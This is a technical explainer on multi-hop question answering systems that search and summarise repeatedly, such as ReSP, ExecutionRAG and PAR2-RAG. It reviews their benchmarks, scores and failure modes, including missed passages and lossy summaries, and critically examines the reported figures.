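# How multi-hop question answering with repeated retrieval and summarisation fails

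## How retrieval, summarisation and repeated queries produce an answer

Multi-hop question answering means answering questions that depend on two or more linked facts, usually in different documents. For example, answering "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" requires finding out that the first president was Sam Nujoma and then who succeeded him, and these two facts may well be on different pages. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, point out that ordinary web queries are often multi-hop questions.

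Large language models can answer some such questions from memory, but what they memorised in training goes out of date and comes without a source that readers can check. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) coupled a language model to a searchable body of text and gave the technique its name, usually shortened to RAG. In the simplest form of RAG, a retriever uses the question as a query and returns the best-matching passages from a collection. The language model then receives the question and those passages and writes an answer.

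A hop is one step of a multi-hop chain, in which the system finds one linked fact. The linking entity (most papers write "bridge entity") is the person, place or thing that the system finds in one hop and asks about in the next. In the Namibian question, it is Nujoma. Some multi-hop questions have no linking entity. For example, to find out whether Argentina or Brazil has won more football World Cups, a system needs two facts, but it can look them up in either order because both names are in the question.

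Mavi and colleagues also define the task formally. Given a question *q* and a set of texts *C*, a system should return an answer *a* if some subset of two or more texts in *C* entails that *a* answers *q*. If no such subset exists, it should return a special symbol for "unanswerable", but many working systems leave out this part of the task.

### Why one search is often not enough

A retriever can only match what is in the query. *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation* (Qi, Lin and colleagues, 2019) uses a question about which of the *Armada* author's novels Steven Spielberg would turn into a film. The question doesn't name the author, Ernest Cline. A search on the question's own words can find the page about *Armada*, but those words have very little to match on the page about Cline. The system can only write a query containing "Ernest Cline" once it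 has read the *Armada* page.

A retriever that compares meanings may miss a page needed for the answer, just as a keyword search does. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about the country where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. The coaster's Wikipedia page identifies the manufacturer, Mack Rides, but the country is on a page about that company. This second page need not share any words or meaning with the question.

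*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) tested a recurrent neural network on Wikipedia questions that mostly need two paragraphs to answer. In one setting, the network received the two right paragraphs mixed with eight wrong ones. In the other, the system had to find them among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, with a single search on the question. On questions with a linking entity, token F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) fell from 59.09 in the first setting to 30.42 in the second. On comparison questions, which name both things to look up, it fell only from 55.05 to 50.70. The network was the same in both settings, and most of the loss came from the search.

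Qi and colleagues then measured how much a better second query could help. They compared the top ten results for the original question with the top five results from each of two well-chosen queries, so both methods returned ten paragraphs. The chosen queries raised recall, the share of needed paragraphs that the search returned, by 6.68% for the first paragraph and 49.09% for the second. As one would expect, the main difficulty was at the second hop. Qi and colleagues derived the queries with knowledge of the right paragraphs, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a working system achieved.

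### The ReSP loop

The natural remedy is to search, read, and search again. *Retrieve, Summarize, Plan* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents ReSP, a system that follows this loop and also summarises what it reads. Every component except the retriever is the same language model with a different prompt and no extra training.

1. The retriever takes the current query and returns the five passages closest to it. In the first round the query is the original question.
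2. The model reads the five passages and writes a short text of whatever bears on the original question. This text goes into a store that the paper names the global evidence memory.
3. From the second round on, the model also answers the current sub-question, a simpler question that it wrote for itself to fill one gap. The sub-question and its answer go into another store, the local pathway memory.
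4. The model reads both memories and replies "Yes" or "No" to whether they allow a complete and accurate answer to the original question.
5. After a "No", the model writes one new sub-question, under an instruction not to repeat an earlier one, and the loop returns to step 1 with that sub-question as the query. After a "Yes", the model writes the final answer from the two memories.

The same procedure can be written in symbols, where *Q* stands for the original question, *q* for the query in round *t*, and *D* for the passages that *q* returns. *G* and *L* are the global and local memories, and the plus sign means "append".

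$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \text{Summarise}(Q, D_t)$$

$$L_t = L_{t-1} + \text{Answer}(q_t, D_t)$$

$$\text{stop if Judge}(Q, G_t, L_t) = \text{Yes}$$

$$\text{final answer} = \text{Generate}(Q, G_t, L_t)$$

The two memories together make up the working summary: the text that a system carries from round to round in place of the passages it has read. Jiang and colleagues had separate reasons for each half. The global memory collects the evidence on the main question, so that the system can tell when it has enough and stop. The local memory keeps a list of what the system has already asked, because earlier loops had a habit of sending the same failed query again. (One detail of the paper does not quite add up. The algorithm gives the retrieved passages to the sub-question step, while the printed prompt for that step has the two memories in their place.)

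This invented question illustrates the loop: "At which university did the chief engineer of the Larkfield Bridge study?" Passage A says that Mara Voss was chief engineer until 1961, and passage B says that Voss studied at Delft. Two other passages could complicate the answer. Passage C says that Tom Ilves was chief engineer when the bridge opened in 1963, and passage D says that Ilves studied at Leeds. For now, the collection lacks C and D.

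In round one, the query is the question itself. The retriever returns passage A, which is about the Larkfield Bridge and its chief engineer, along with four irrelevant passages. It doesn't return passage B, which is about a person called Voss and never mentions a bridge. The model writes into the global memory that Mara Voss was chief engineer of the Larkfield Bridge. The local memory stays empty because there is no sub-question yet. The judging step returns "No" because nothing so far concerns a university, and the model writes the sub-question "At which university did Mara Voss study?"

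That query contains the linking entity, and in round two the retriever returns passage B. The global memory now records that Voss studied at Delft, and the local memory gains the sub-question with its answer, "Delft". The judging step returns "Yes", and the model reads the memories and answers "Delft".

At that point the system has sufficient evidence, meaning retrieved text that contains enough to establish the answer. Neither passage A nor passage B would be sufficient alone. If the question belonged to a benchmark, its makers would have marked A and B as gold passages, the ones needed for the correct answer. A run can have sufficient evidence without a gold passage if another page states the same fact, because sufficiency depends on what the retrieved text says rather than on labels attached in advance.

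In the formulas above, the passages *D* appear only in the two summarising steps. The step that writes "Delft" receives a few sentences from earlier calls to the model, but not passage A or B. The summary left out "until 1961", which made no difference here. If passage C were in the collection, that omission could change the answer, and the answering step could not recover the date.

The loop is limited to three rounds. If the judging step returns "No" for the third time, ReSP goes on to the answering step anyway. The prompt for that step allows only the answer and no other words, so the model has little room to abstain by saying that the evidence does not settle the question. Read literally, the algorithm also has the model write another sub-question after the third "No", but no search uses it.

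### Three benchmarks and two scores

Jiang and colleagues tested ReSP on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Much of the published evidence on multi-hop systems comes from these two benchmarks and a third, MuSiQue. Their makers labelled different things in each, which limits what researchers can measure with them.

For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write questions that needed both. The workers wrote 112,779 questions and marked the sentences they had relied on. Each question comes with two gold paragraphs and a list of supporting sentences, but not the intermediate answer or the order of the steps. In a manual check of 100 questions, 42% required the reader to identify a linking entity first, 27% were comparisons, and about 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs.

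Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated the 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultihopQA from templates, using Wikipedia and the fact database Wikidata. They also included the reasoning path as a set of triples. For a question about the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter, the triples record that the father of the 7th Earl was the 6th Earl, and that the father of the 6th Earl was the 5th. Comparing a system's reasoning path with these triples would reveal whether it had named the right grandfather but the wrong father. Some questions require both linking entities and making a comparison, such as which of two films has the older director. These questions have four gold paragraphs.

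*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) showed that models could often answer questions in the other two benchmarks without connecting the facts, and introduced a benchmark meant to make this harder. One HotpotQA question asks, in effect, for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The accompanying paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without finding out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The paper argues that such shortcuts spoil a benchmark because, on long questions, they can easily succeed more often than working through every hop. If a model gets each hop right independently with probability *p*, it gets through all *k* hops with probability at most *p* to the power *k*. When *p* is 0.9, that is about 0.73 for three hops and 0.66 for four. A shortcut straight to the last hop succeeds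 with the same probability however long the chain is.

Trivedi and colleagues therefore built their questions from single-hop ones and threw out pairs in which a strong model could answer the later question without the earlier answer. Their dataset, MuSiQue, has 24,814 questions of two to four hops. Answering one of them, about the currency used where Billy Giles died, means going from Belfast to Northern Ireland to the pound sterling. The dataset labels every sub-question, every intermediate answer and a supporting paragraph for each hop, so researchers can see at which hop a system went wrong. A second version pairs each question with an unanswerable copy that has the same wording but paragraphs that lack the answer to one hop. These copies penalise systems that always give an answer.

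All three benchmarks are old for the field but still in use. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports results on the 2,417 answerable development questions of MuSiQue, *ConRAG* (2026) uses MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, and *KGCaRe* (2026) uses a sample of 500 HotpotQA questions.

The usual scores are older still. Yang and colleagues took them over from Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, a benchmark of questions about single passages. Exact match gives 1 if the system's answer is the same string as the reference answer and 0 if it is not. Token F1 gives credit for shared words. Precision *P* is the share of words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference, recall *R* is the share of reference words that occur in the answer, and

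$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the reference answer is "Barack Obama" and the system answers "President Barack Obama", exact match is 0, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. When a question has several accepted answers, the best match counts, as *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016) describes for SQuAD.

F1 penalises harmless differences in wording less, and sometimes plain errors too. Suppose the reference answer to the Larkfield question is "University of Delft". A system that wrongly answers "University of Leeds" still scores 0.67 because two of its three words match. If the reference is just "Delft", the correct answer "Delft University" also scores 0.67. Such cases partly cancel out over a thousand questions, but they can matter when two systems are only a point or two apart. Neither score takes into account where the answer came from. HotpotQA offers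 a joint F1, which multiplies the precision and recall of the answer by those of the supporting sentences, but ReSP's results do not include it.

### What ReSP scored in 2024

Jiang and colleagues ran ReSP with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, and a retriever that searched about 20 million Wikipedia passages. They used the first 1,000 questions in each benchmark's development set and averaged the results over five runs. The other systems in the table used the same model.

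| System (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 2024) | HotpotQA, F1 | 2WikiMultihopQA, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 28.4 | 33.9 |
| One search | 38.6 | 20.1 |
| IRCoT | 43.1 | 32.4 |
| ReSP | 47.2 | 38.3 |

IRCoT, by Khot and colleagues, repeats its searches but keeps the retrieved paragraphs whole. ReSP beat the best rival by 4.1 points on HotpotQA and by 4.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The second gain is less impressive than it looks, because the best rival score there, 33.9, is also what the model scored with no retrieval, and a single search made that score much worse. About half of the questions in the full 2WikiMultihopQA set are comparisons of some kind, which the model has a fair chance of guessing because it only has to choose between two names or between yes and no. This may account for part of its score without retrieval.

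On HotpotQA, summarising cut the retrieved text from an average of about 510 words per question to the 87 or so that the answering step received. When Jiang and colleagues raised the number of passages per round from five to as many as fifteen, ReSP's score held steady, while the scores of IRCoT and the single search fell. ReSP took 9.5 minutes to process 200 HotpotQA questions, compared with 41.8 minutes for IRCoT and just over one minute for a single search.

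Runs on HotpotQA averaged 1.24 rounds. Every run has at least one round, so at most 24% of questions led to a second search, although nearly every question in the benchmark needs two paragraphs. The first search may often have retrieved both paragraphs, or the judging step may often have ended the search too soon, but the average doesn't show which.

These numbers are out of date as a guide to what language models can do. The loop and most of the points where it can fail are less dated.

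### Other ways to run the loop

Systems before and after ReSP have arranged the same steps differently, and the arrangement determines which failures are possible. At each step of IRCoT, from 2022, the model writes one sentence of reasoning, and the system uses that sentence as a search query and adds the new paragraphs to those already retrieved, up to fifteen in all. With the GPT-3 model code-davinci-002, IRCoT improved on a single search by 7.1 F1 points on HotpotQA, 13.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 7.1 on MuSiQue. Its final reader receives the original paragraphs rather than a summary, but these include all the irrelevant paragraphs retrieved, a burden that ReSP was designed to reduce.

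*ReSCORE* (2025) describes a system that carries one-sentence "thoughts" from round to round and answers from both these thoughts and the passages from the latest search. If the model outputs "unknown", the system writes another thought and a new query, for up to six rounds. Training the retriever inside this loop, while leaving the language model (Llama-3.1-8B) unchanged, raised F1 from 23.8 to 32.7 on MuSiQue and from 41.6 to 59.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

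In 2025 several groups began to train models to search. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model decides when to search, writes its own queries, and receives the passages as part of its running text. The reward depends only on exact match on the final answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, exact match rose from 29.9% with a single search to 43.3% on HotpotQA, and from 5.8% to 19.6% on MuSiQue. *ReSearch* (2025) takes a similar approach and, like *Search-R1*, gives the model no worked examples of reasoning to copy. This kind of reward gives a correct guess the same score as a correct answer that the passages support.

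The current form of the loop is the deep-research agent, a model that searches, opens documents and revises its plan over many steps. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that these agents are converging on the same cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) reports that a run often takes hundreds of steps. A run's trajectory is its full record, including the queries, passages, summaries, decisions and answer.

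*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) compared how six agents built on open-weight models answered 830 hard questions by searching a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The median run used between 14 and 33 searches, depending on the model, whereas ReSP allowed three. Accuracy ranged from 38.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 74.1% for GLM 5.1, which searched the least.

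These agents kept their search results in the running text, and the median run ended with between 52,000 and 86,000 tokens (word pieces). One agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, finished 38.0% of its runs without an answer, overwhelmingly because the text had become too long for the model to take in. Summaries have therefore returned. For example, the search agent in *FALCA* (2026) can compress its history into verified facts, unresolved constraints and future plans. This summary serves much the same purpose as ReSP's two memories.

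## Evidence the search never finds

Suppose a system gets the Larkfield question wrong, and passage B, which names Mara Voss's university, never appeared in its search results. The collection may lack passage B, or the retriever may rank it too low whatever the query. Or a search for "Mara Voss university" might have returned passage B at once, but the system kept searching for the bridge instead. The system may also have retrieved the page on Voss that the benchmark lists as the right one, so the search looks successful in the logs, but the page doesn't name her university.

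These causes need different fixes. Better queries help when the system never sent a suitable one, but if no query would return the passage, a better retriever or a larger collection can help. If no page in the collection contains the fact, neither better queries nor a better retriever will find it.

### Showing that a missing passage was within reach

In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate bad retrieval from bad questions. They call it search drift when a search stops pursuing an unresolved sub-question. The system may drop the sub-question, follow the wrong linking entity, or keep looking for facts it already has.

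The record of a run doesn't show which cause was at work, because both end in the same way, with a gold passage that never turned up. Proving that no query would have worked is also hopeless in practice, since there is no end to the queries one could try. The opposite is easy to prove. In symbols, a retriever *R* can reach passage *p* in a collection *K* if

$$p \in R(u; K) \text{ for some query } u$$

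and a single successful *u* is enough. So Wei and colleagues kept the retriever and the collection the same and changed only how the system chose its queries. If a missing passage now turns up, the old retriever could have returned it all along. If they had changed the retriever too, the new one might have found the passage with the very same query, which would prove nothing about the old one. The argument also works in one direction only: a passage that stays missing may be out of reach, or the system may have failed to ask for it a second time.

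Requiring only that some query can retrieve a passage is a low bar, because almost any retriever would return the passage for a query that copied one of its sentences. No system could write that query before reading the passage, so the test should be whether a system can write a suitable query from the question and what it has found so far. A passage retrieved in a real run meets this stricter test.

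### The register of open sub-questions

Wei and colleagues added a list of the sub-questions still to be answered to an existing search agent, A-RAG, so that only its queries would change. They call the list a requirement register and the resulting system ExecutionRAG. Both systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and could search by keyword, search by meaning, or open a passage directly.

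Each entry in the register holds a sub-question, a short note on the evidence so far, the passages that support it, and a status. "Pending" entries are waiting, the "active" entry guides the current search, "resolved" entries have an answer, and "retired" entries turned out to rest on a mistake.

1. The system searches once with the original question, and the model writes the register from the question and the results.
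2. The model makes one entry active and writes a query from the original question, that entry's sub-question and its note.
3. The model reads what comes back and updates the entries that the new passages bear on.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until no entry is open, and then answers. It has to stop after 15 rounds or 128,000 tokens in any case.

The model decides when an entry is resolved, and it can be wrong. Ordinary code ensures that an open entry leaves the list only if the model explicitly retires it, and that the list of supporting passages never shrinks. The register is almost the reverse of ReSP's local memory, which records the sub-questions that the system has already asked.

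ExecutionRAG answered a four-hop question from MuSiQue that A-RAG did not. The question asks for the day of a feast in the city where the only music company larger than the record label of *Vilaiyaadu Mankatha* has its headquarters. ExecutionRAG identified the label as Sony Music, the larger company as Universal Music Group and the city as Santa Monica. It then searched for "feast, Santa Monica, California" and gave the correct answer, May 4, after six rounds. A-RAG searched for feasts and cities before it had identified the city. It opened the key passage in round seven and had the name it needed in its text, but it kept sending general queries about feast days without that name and gave up in round thirteen.

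### Why fewer missing passages did not mean many more right answers

Wei and colleagues ran both systems on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, once with each of two embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a retriever can compare meanings. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, decided which answers were wrong, and the researchers assigned each wrong answer one cause.

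| Wrong answers, GPT-4o-mini (2024) | A-RAG, MiniLM | ExecutionRAG, MiniLM | A-RAG, Qwen3 | ExecutionRAG, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 | 383 | 274 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 | 45 | 121 |
| Gave up | 36 | 70 | 69 | 99 |
| Probable grading error | 81 | 91 | 80 | 78 |
| Total | 551 | 533 | 577 | 572 |

With MiniLM, missing-evidence errors fell by 148, but other errors rose by 130, so the total fell by only 18. With Qwen3, missing-evidence errors fell by 109 and other errors rose by 104, so the total fell by only five. One reason is that even when the search found another passage, GPT-4o-mini still had to decide whether the passages settled each sub-question and then put the facts together. It sometimes closed a sub-question too early, and it gave up more often than before.

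The other reason is that part of the fall from 382 to 234 may be relabelling. If ExecutionRAG marked a sub-question as resolved while a gold passage was still missing, Wei and colleagues counted the mistake as a reasoning error. They counted it as missing evidence when A-RAG answered from the same incomplete evidence, because A-RAG has no register that would show the mistake.

The table doesn't divide ExecutionRAG's 138 reasoning errors between runs that had every passage and runs that did not. If ExecutionRAG made as many reasoning errors with every passage as A-RAG did (52), the other 86 belong under missing evidence, and the MiniLM fall shrinks from 148 to 62. The same assumption cuts the Qwen3 fall from 109 to 33. In the worst case, where all the reasoning errors came from runs that lacked a passage, the MiniLM fall would be only 10 and the Qwen3 count would rise by 12. That seems unlikely,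 but the counts don't rule it out. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry as a reason why A-RAG's premature answers may be undercounted.

With MiniLM, ExecutionRAG's accuracy of 50.2% in the main results implies 498 wrong answers, not the 533 counted in the error analysis. Wei and colleagues attribute the higher figure to a separate pass for that analysis. If 498 is right, the register prevented 53 errors rather than 18, still far short of 148. With Qwen3 the two sets of figures agree, and accuracy rose only from 42.3% to 42.8%.

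None of these numbers measures how common search drift is. The two systems fail on different questions, so a net fall of 148 could mean that the register fixed 200 runs and caused 52 new failures. The model also chose its searches with some randomness, so even a second run of plain A-RAG would probably have missed different passages. Some of the 234 remaining cases may also be drift, since failing to find a passage with the register doesn't rule it out. Wei and colleagues state that the reduction is not a lower bound on drift. Yet in their introduction they call search drift the dominant failure because 66–69% of A-RAG's wrong answers lacked a required passage, a figure that includes passages missing for any reason.

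The register improved accuracy even when the system retrieved little extra text. On 2WikiMultihopQA, ExecutionRAG retrieved almost the same amount as A-RAG, and accuracy rose from 59.8% to 74.3%. On MuSiQue, though, it retrieved 7,161 tokens per question against A-RAG's 5,015, and cost nearly twice as much. *Finding What Matters* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from a running index of names and relations, tested with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the index from the answering step lowered scores by about 3%, and removing it from the searches as well lowered them by over 8%, so most of its benefit seems to have come from better queries.

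### The North Star example

Wei and colleagues introduce search drift with a two-hop MuSiQue question about who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The benchmark's answer is Helen Pitts Douglass, with Frederick Douglass as the publisher. A-RAG's first search returned a passage that mentions William Cooper Nell, who, according to Wei and colleagues, wrote for the paper but did not publish it. A-RAG then searched for Nell's wife, and after five rounds it answered "Sarah Jane Emery". ExecutionRAG identified Douglass in its first search and needed only one more round.

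The historical record contradicts them. The Library of Congress's *Frederick Douglass Newspapers, 1847 to 1874* names Nell as Douglass's first publisher. The local history page *Frederick Douglass' Newspapers* notes that the banner of the early issues lists Nell as publisher and John Dick as printer. A library's catalogue record based on the first issue, *North star (Rochester, N.Y.)*, also lists Nell as publisher and Douglass as editor.

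So the question has more than one defensible answer. If "publisher" means the man named as publisher in the newspaper, Nell is a correct linking entity and A-RAG was right to search for his wife, though it still got her wrong, since Nell married Frances Ann Ames. If it means Douglass, the answer is still not quite settled, because he married twice. He was married to Anna Murray while *The North Star* was being published, and he married Helen Pitts in 1884.

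This makes the example a poor illustration of search drift, and the Santa Monica question is a much clearer one. A-RAG may well have been lucky, if the passage it read mentioned Nell only as a writer, but it did not abandon the question. It followed one reading of an ambiguous question, and the benchmark accepts only the other. The reachability argument still holds, because ExecutionRAG found the page on Douglass with the same retriever. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for the error counts. If a system follows a valid path that the benchmark's makers didn't think of, a count based on gold passages can record the result as missing evidence. One example can't show how many of the 382 cases are like this.

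### When the right passage lacks the fact

Standard retrieval scores measure only whether the gold passage was retrieved. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) also checked whether the retrieved text contained the fact needed at each hop. In their system, GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote a sub-question at each hop, and a keyword retriever added three passages from a collection of about 507,000.

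GPT-4.1-mini also served as the judge. For each hop, it was given MuSiQue's own sub-question and all the passages retrieved so far, but not the correct answer, and it judged whether the passages contained an answer. Its verdicts matched human ones in 92% of 200 test cases.

The judge found an answer at 68.5% of first hops, 43.7% of second hops, 30.7% of third hops and 18.5% of fourth hops. Some fall along a chain is expected, but the mix of questions may exaggerate it a little, because only 405 of the 2,417 questions have a fourth hop and the longer questions may be harder from the beginning.

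Mo and colleagues then compared these verdicts with the gold passages at 6,401 hops. The gold passage was missing at 30.7% of hops. At another 27.3%, the system had the gold passage, but the judge did not find the fact. At the remaining 42.0%, the system had the passage and the judge found the fact. They call the 27.3% extraction failures, which is slightly misleading because, in their account, the fact is not there to extract. They call the wider problem the "fact-grounding gap". Extraction failures make up 47% of the failures at individual hops (27.3 / (27.3 + 30.7)), so Mo and colleagues conclude that even a perfect retriever would leave nearly half of those failures unsolved.

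### Is it really nearly half?

A stricter count in the same paper includes only the hops where the system had retrieved that hop's gold passage. There were 3,275 of these, and the judge found the fact at 2,677 and failed to find it at the other 598. Those failures make up 9% of all hops, instead of 27.3%, and only 18% of the 3,259 hops that the judge marked unanswerable.

The looser count adds 1,164 hops at which the system supposedly had the gold passage. The judge found an answer at 13 of these, or about 1%, compared with 15% of the hops where the gold passage was missing by the stricter count. It would be very strange for having the right passage to make an answer so much less likely. Perhaps the looser count includes passages retrieved at a later hop, after the judge had looked, but Mo and colleagues don't define it closely enough to tell.

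Other figures in the paper fit the stricter count better. Mo and colleagues write that extraction failures stay around 9% at every hop depth, which can't average to 27.3%. Their repair experiments also treat the gold passage as missing at 48.9% of hops, not 30.7%.

Extraction failures were rarer still on HotpotQA, at 3.1% of hops with the keyword retriever and 4.5% with one that compares meanings. The keyword retriever missed the gold passage at 46.9% of hops, about fifteen times as often, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same questions. In 2WikiMultihopQA the rate was 2.7% for comparison questions and 16.6% for multi-step ones.

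Even 598 may be too high. In 12 of the 16 cases where the judge and the human disagreed, the judge had rejected passages that the human accepted. Mo and colleagues also searched the collection for any other passage that stated the missing fact, and found none in 97.7% of the MuSiQue cases. They take this as proof of a gap in the collection. But MuSiQue's makers chose a supporting paragraph for every sub-question, so a failed search could equally mean that the label is faulty or the judge is too strict. The fact-grounding gap probably exists, but "nearly half" is not a reliable estimate for MuSiQue, let alone for multi-hop questions in general.

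### What a second search repaired

Mo and colleagues also trained a small classifier to flag hops that lacked the needed fact, and had the system search again at those hops. They tried two methods. One rephrased the sub-question and added three more passages. The other, called reranking, fetched twenty candidate passages and used a second model to choose the best three.

On MuSiQue, rephrasing raised accuracy from 51.9% to 55.6%, and reranking raised it from 51.8% to 60.3%. The improvement came from cases where the gold passage had been missing, in which accuracy rose by 8.6 points with rephrasing and 25.3 points with reranking. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points in cases where the system already had the gold passage but not the fact.

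The rephrasing method changes the query but not the retriever, so any passage it recovered was one the retriever could already find, which is the condition Wei and colleagues set. The much larger gain from reranking suggests that many missing passages were already in the top twenty results, below the cut-off of three. In those cases the query was good enough, but the system kept too few results. This makes bad retrieval harder to distinguish from bad questions, because whether a query "returns" a passage depends partly on how many results the system keeps.

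The flat result for extraction failures is the best evidence that they are a separate problem, but it also seems to rest on the looser count. If the extra cases in that count are passages the system retrieved late, a second search would not help with them either, because the system found them anyway.

Searching again at every hop sometimes did worse than searching again only at the hops the classifier flagged. On three-hop MuSiQue questions, searching again at every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, while doing so only at flagged hops raised it by 2.1 points. Mo and colleagues attribute the drop to unnecessary passages, which can mislead the model at later steps. On HotpotQA, which has shorter chains, searching again at every hop gave the highest accuracy, at 57.1%, compared with 53.2% for flagged hops only and 48.1% for no second search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a second search made almost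 no difference. The system answered 78.8% of those questions correctly without one, and Mo and colleagues suggest that the first search succeeds because the well-known people and places in the questions are covered well enough.

### Searching widely before committing

A system can also try to avoid a bad start by running several different searches before it settles on a line of reasoning. In *PAR2-RAG*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a two-stage system. In the first stage, a planner writes roughly five queries on different aspects of the question, and the system pools the best results. In the second, the system enters the usual search loop.

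For the Larkfield question, the planner might write separate queries about the bridge's engineers, construction and opening. If the collection contained passage C, which names Tom Ilves as chief engineer in 1963, one of these searches would have a fair chance of returning it before the system settled on Voss. The second stage is still necessary because the planner can't yet include the names Voss or Ilves in its queries.

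Li and colleagues tested the system and each of its stages on 500 questions per benchmark. In the table, "complete" is the share of questions for which the search found every required document.

| System (GPT-4.1, 2025) | MuSiQue, complete | MuSiQue, accuracy | 2WikiMultihopQA, complete | 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | 42.0% | 49.8% | 62.2% | 82.0% |
| Wide search only | 42.8% | 53.9% | 58.8% | 83.5% |
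| Loop only | 39.2% | 51.6% | 54.8% | 86.8% |
| Both stages | 46.0% | 61.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |

The two stages worked much better together than separately. On 2WikiMultihopQA, each stage alone found complete evidence less often than IRCoT, but the combination beat IRCoT by 10.6 points. Some of this gain may come from more searching, since the full system can run its planned queries and then a whole search loop.

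On MuSiQue, the system answered 61.5% of the questions correctly, 11.7 points more than IRCoT (the paper's "23.5%" is the relative gain). The share of questions for which the search found every required document rose by only 4 points, and the search still missed at least one document for 54% of the questions. The system therefore answered at least 15.5% of all the questions correctly without complete evidence. The model may have found the missing fact on another page, remembered it or guessed. Memory is a serious possibility, because GPT-4.1 answered 33.8% of the questions correctly without retrieval when prompted to reason step by step.

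Newer models narrow the gap but don't close it. With GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) at medium reasoning, IRCoT answered 62.2% of the MuSiQue questions correctly and the two-stage system answered 68.3%. The wide search alone reached 66.1%, so it accounted for most of the advantage over IRCoT. Li and colleagues also varied the number of search steps in a smaller test with GPT-4.1 on 300 MuSiQue questions. Accuracy rose from 61% with three steps to 68% with seven, then fell to 63% with ten.

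## What summaries leave out or get wrong

The system can lose a fact it needs even when a search returns the right passage. ReSP's later steps receive only the summary, so they cannot use anything the summariser left out.

### Fresh summaries and running summaries

A summariser receives a question and some newly retrieved passages, and returns a shorter text. ReSP writes a fresh summary of each round's passages and appends it to the earlier ones, which it never changes. Other systems keep a running summary, which the model rewrites in every round. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKGV*, use one in a system that checks facts for a database, and define it in effect as

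$$S_{t+1} = \text{Summarise}(S_t, q_t, R_t)$$

where *S* is the summary, *q* the latest query and *R* the passages it returned. The new version takes the place of the old one. The prompt in *MARDoc* (2026), a system for questions about long documents, is explicit that the new memory "must completely replace the old memory".

When summaries are appended, a fact has to be included only once, but in a running summary every rewrite has to keep it. If each rewrite independently keeps the fact with probability *r*, the fact survives *k* rewrites with probability *r* to the power *k*. When *r* is 0.95, that is about 0.86 after three rewrites and 0.60 after ten. Real rewrites are not independent, because a model that kept a fact once will probably keep it again for the same reason, so these figures only illustrate how small losses can add up.

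In an example from *AMBER* (2026), an agent was looking for the most recent cancelled order on a website. It correctly recorded an order from May 23, but later dropped that order when rewriting its memory and kept only older ones. It then answered with an order from April. A second agent, which could add to its memory but not overwrite it, kept the May order and answered correctly. The paper presents this as an illustration and doesn't estimate how often such losses happen.

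Running summaries have the advantage of staying short however long the search goes on, and the model can correct an old entry when new evidence arrives. ReSP can't remove entries from its memory, so false ones stay there.

### Five kinds of error

The simplest error is omitting a fact, which can be reasonable at the time. *ConvMem* (2026) gives the example of a question about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. An agent reads a long series of documents in order and updates a fixed-size memory. The page on Shirley Temple comes first, when nothing yet connects her with the question, so the agent leaves her government career out of its memory. Much later, it reads the page on the film and learns that she played the part. A system that can search could then look her up by name, but an agent that reads the text only once can't go back.

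A summary can also contain two correct facts but not the link between them. In *IterSynth*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe this failure in their own search agent, where a planner writes the queries and a synthesiser rewrites the summary. On some questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, the synthesiser recorded two people or things and their attributes but left out how they were related. The planner then drew a wrong conclusion, although the agent had retrieved everything it needed. In a multi-hop question, the relation is often what a hop is meant to find. The Larkfield summary would be useless for answering the question if it recorded that Mara Voss studied at Delft and that the Larkfield Bridge had a chief engineer, but not that Voss was that engineer.

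When a summary drops a date or a qualifier, the remaining statement looks complete but means something else. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) studied agents that carry out tasks in simulated apps. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a plan to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including those the friend hadn't asked for.

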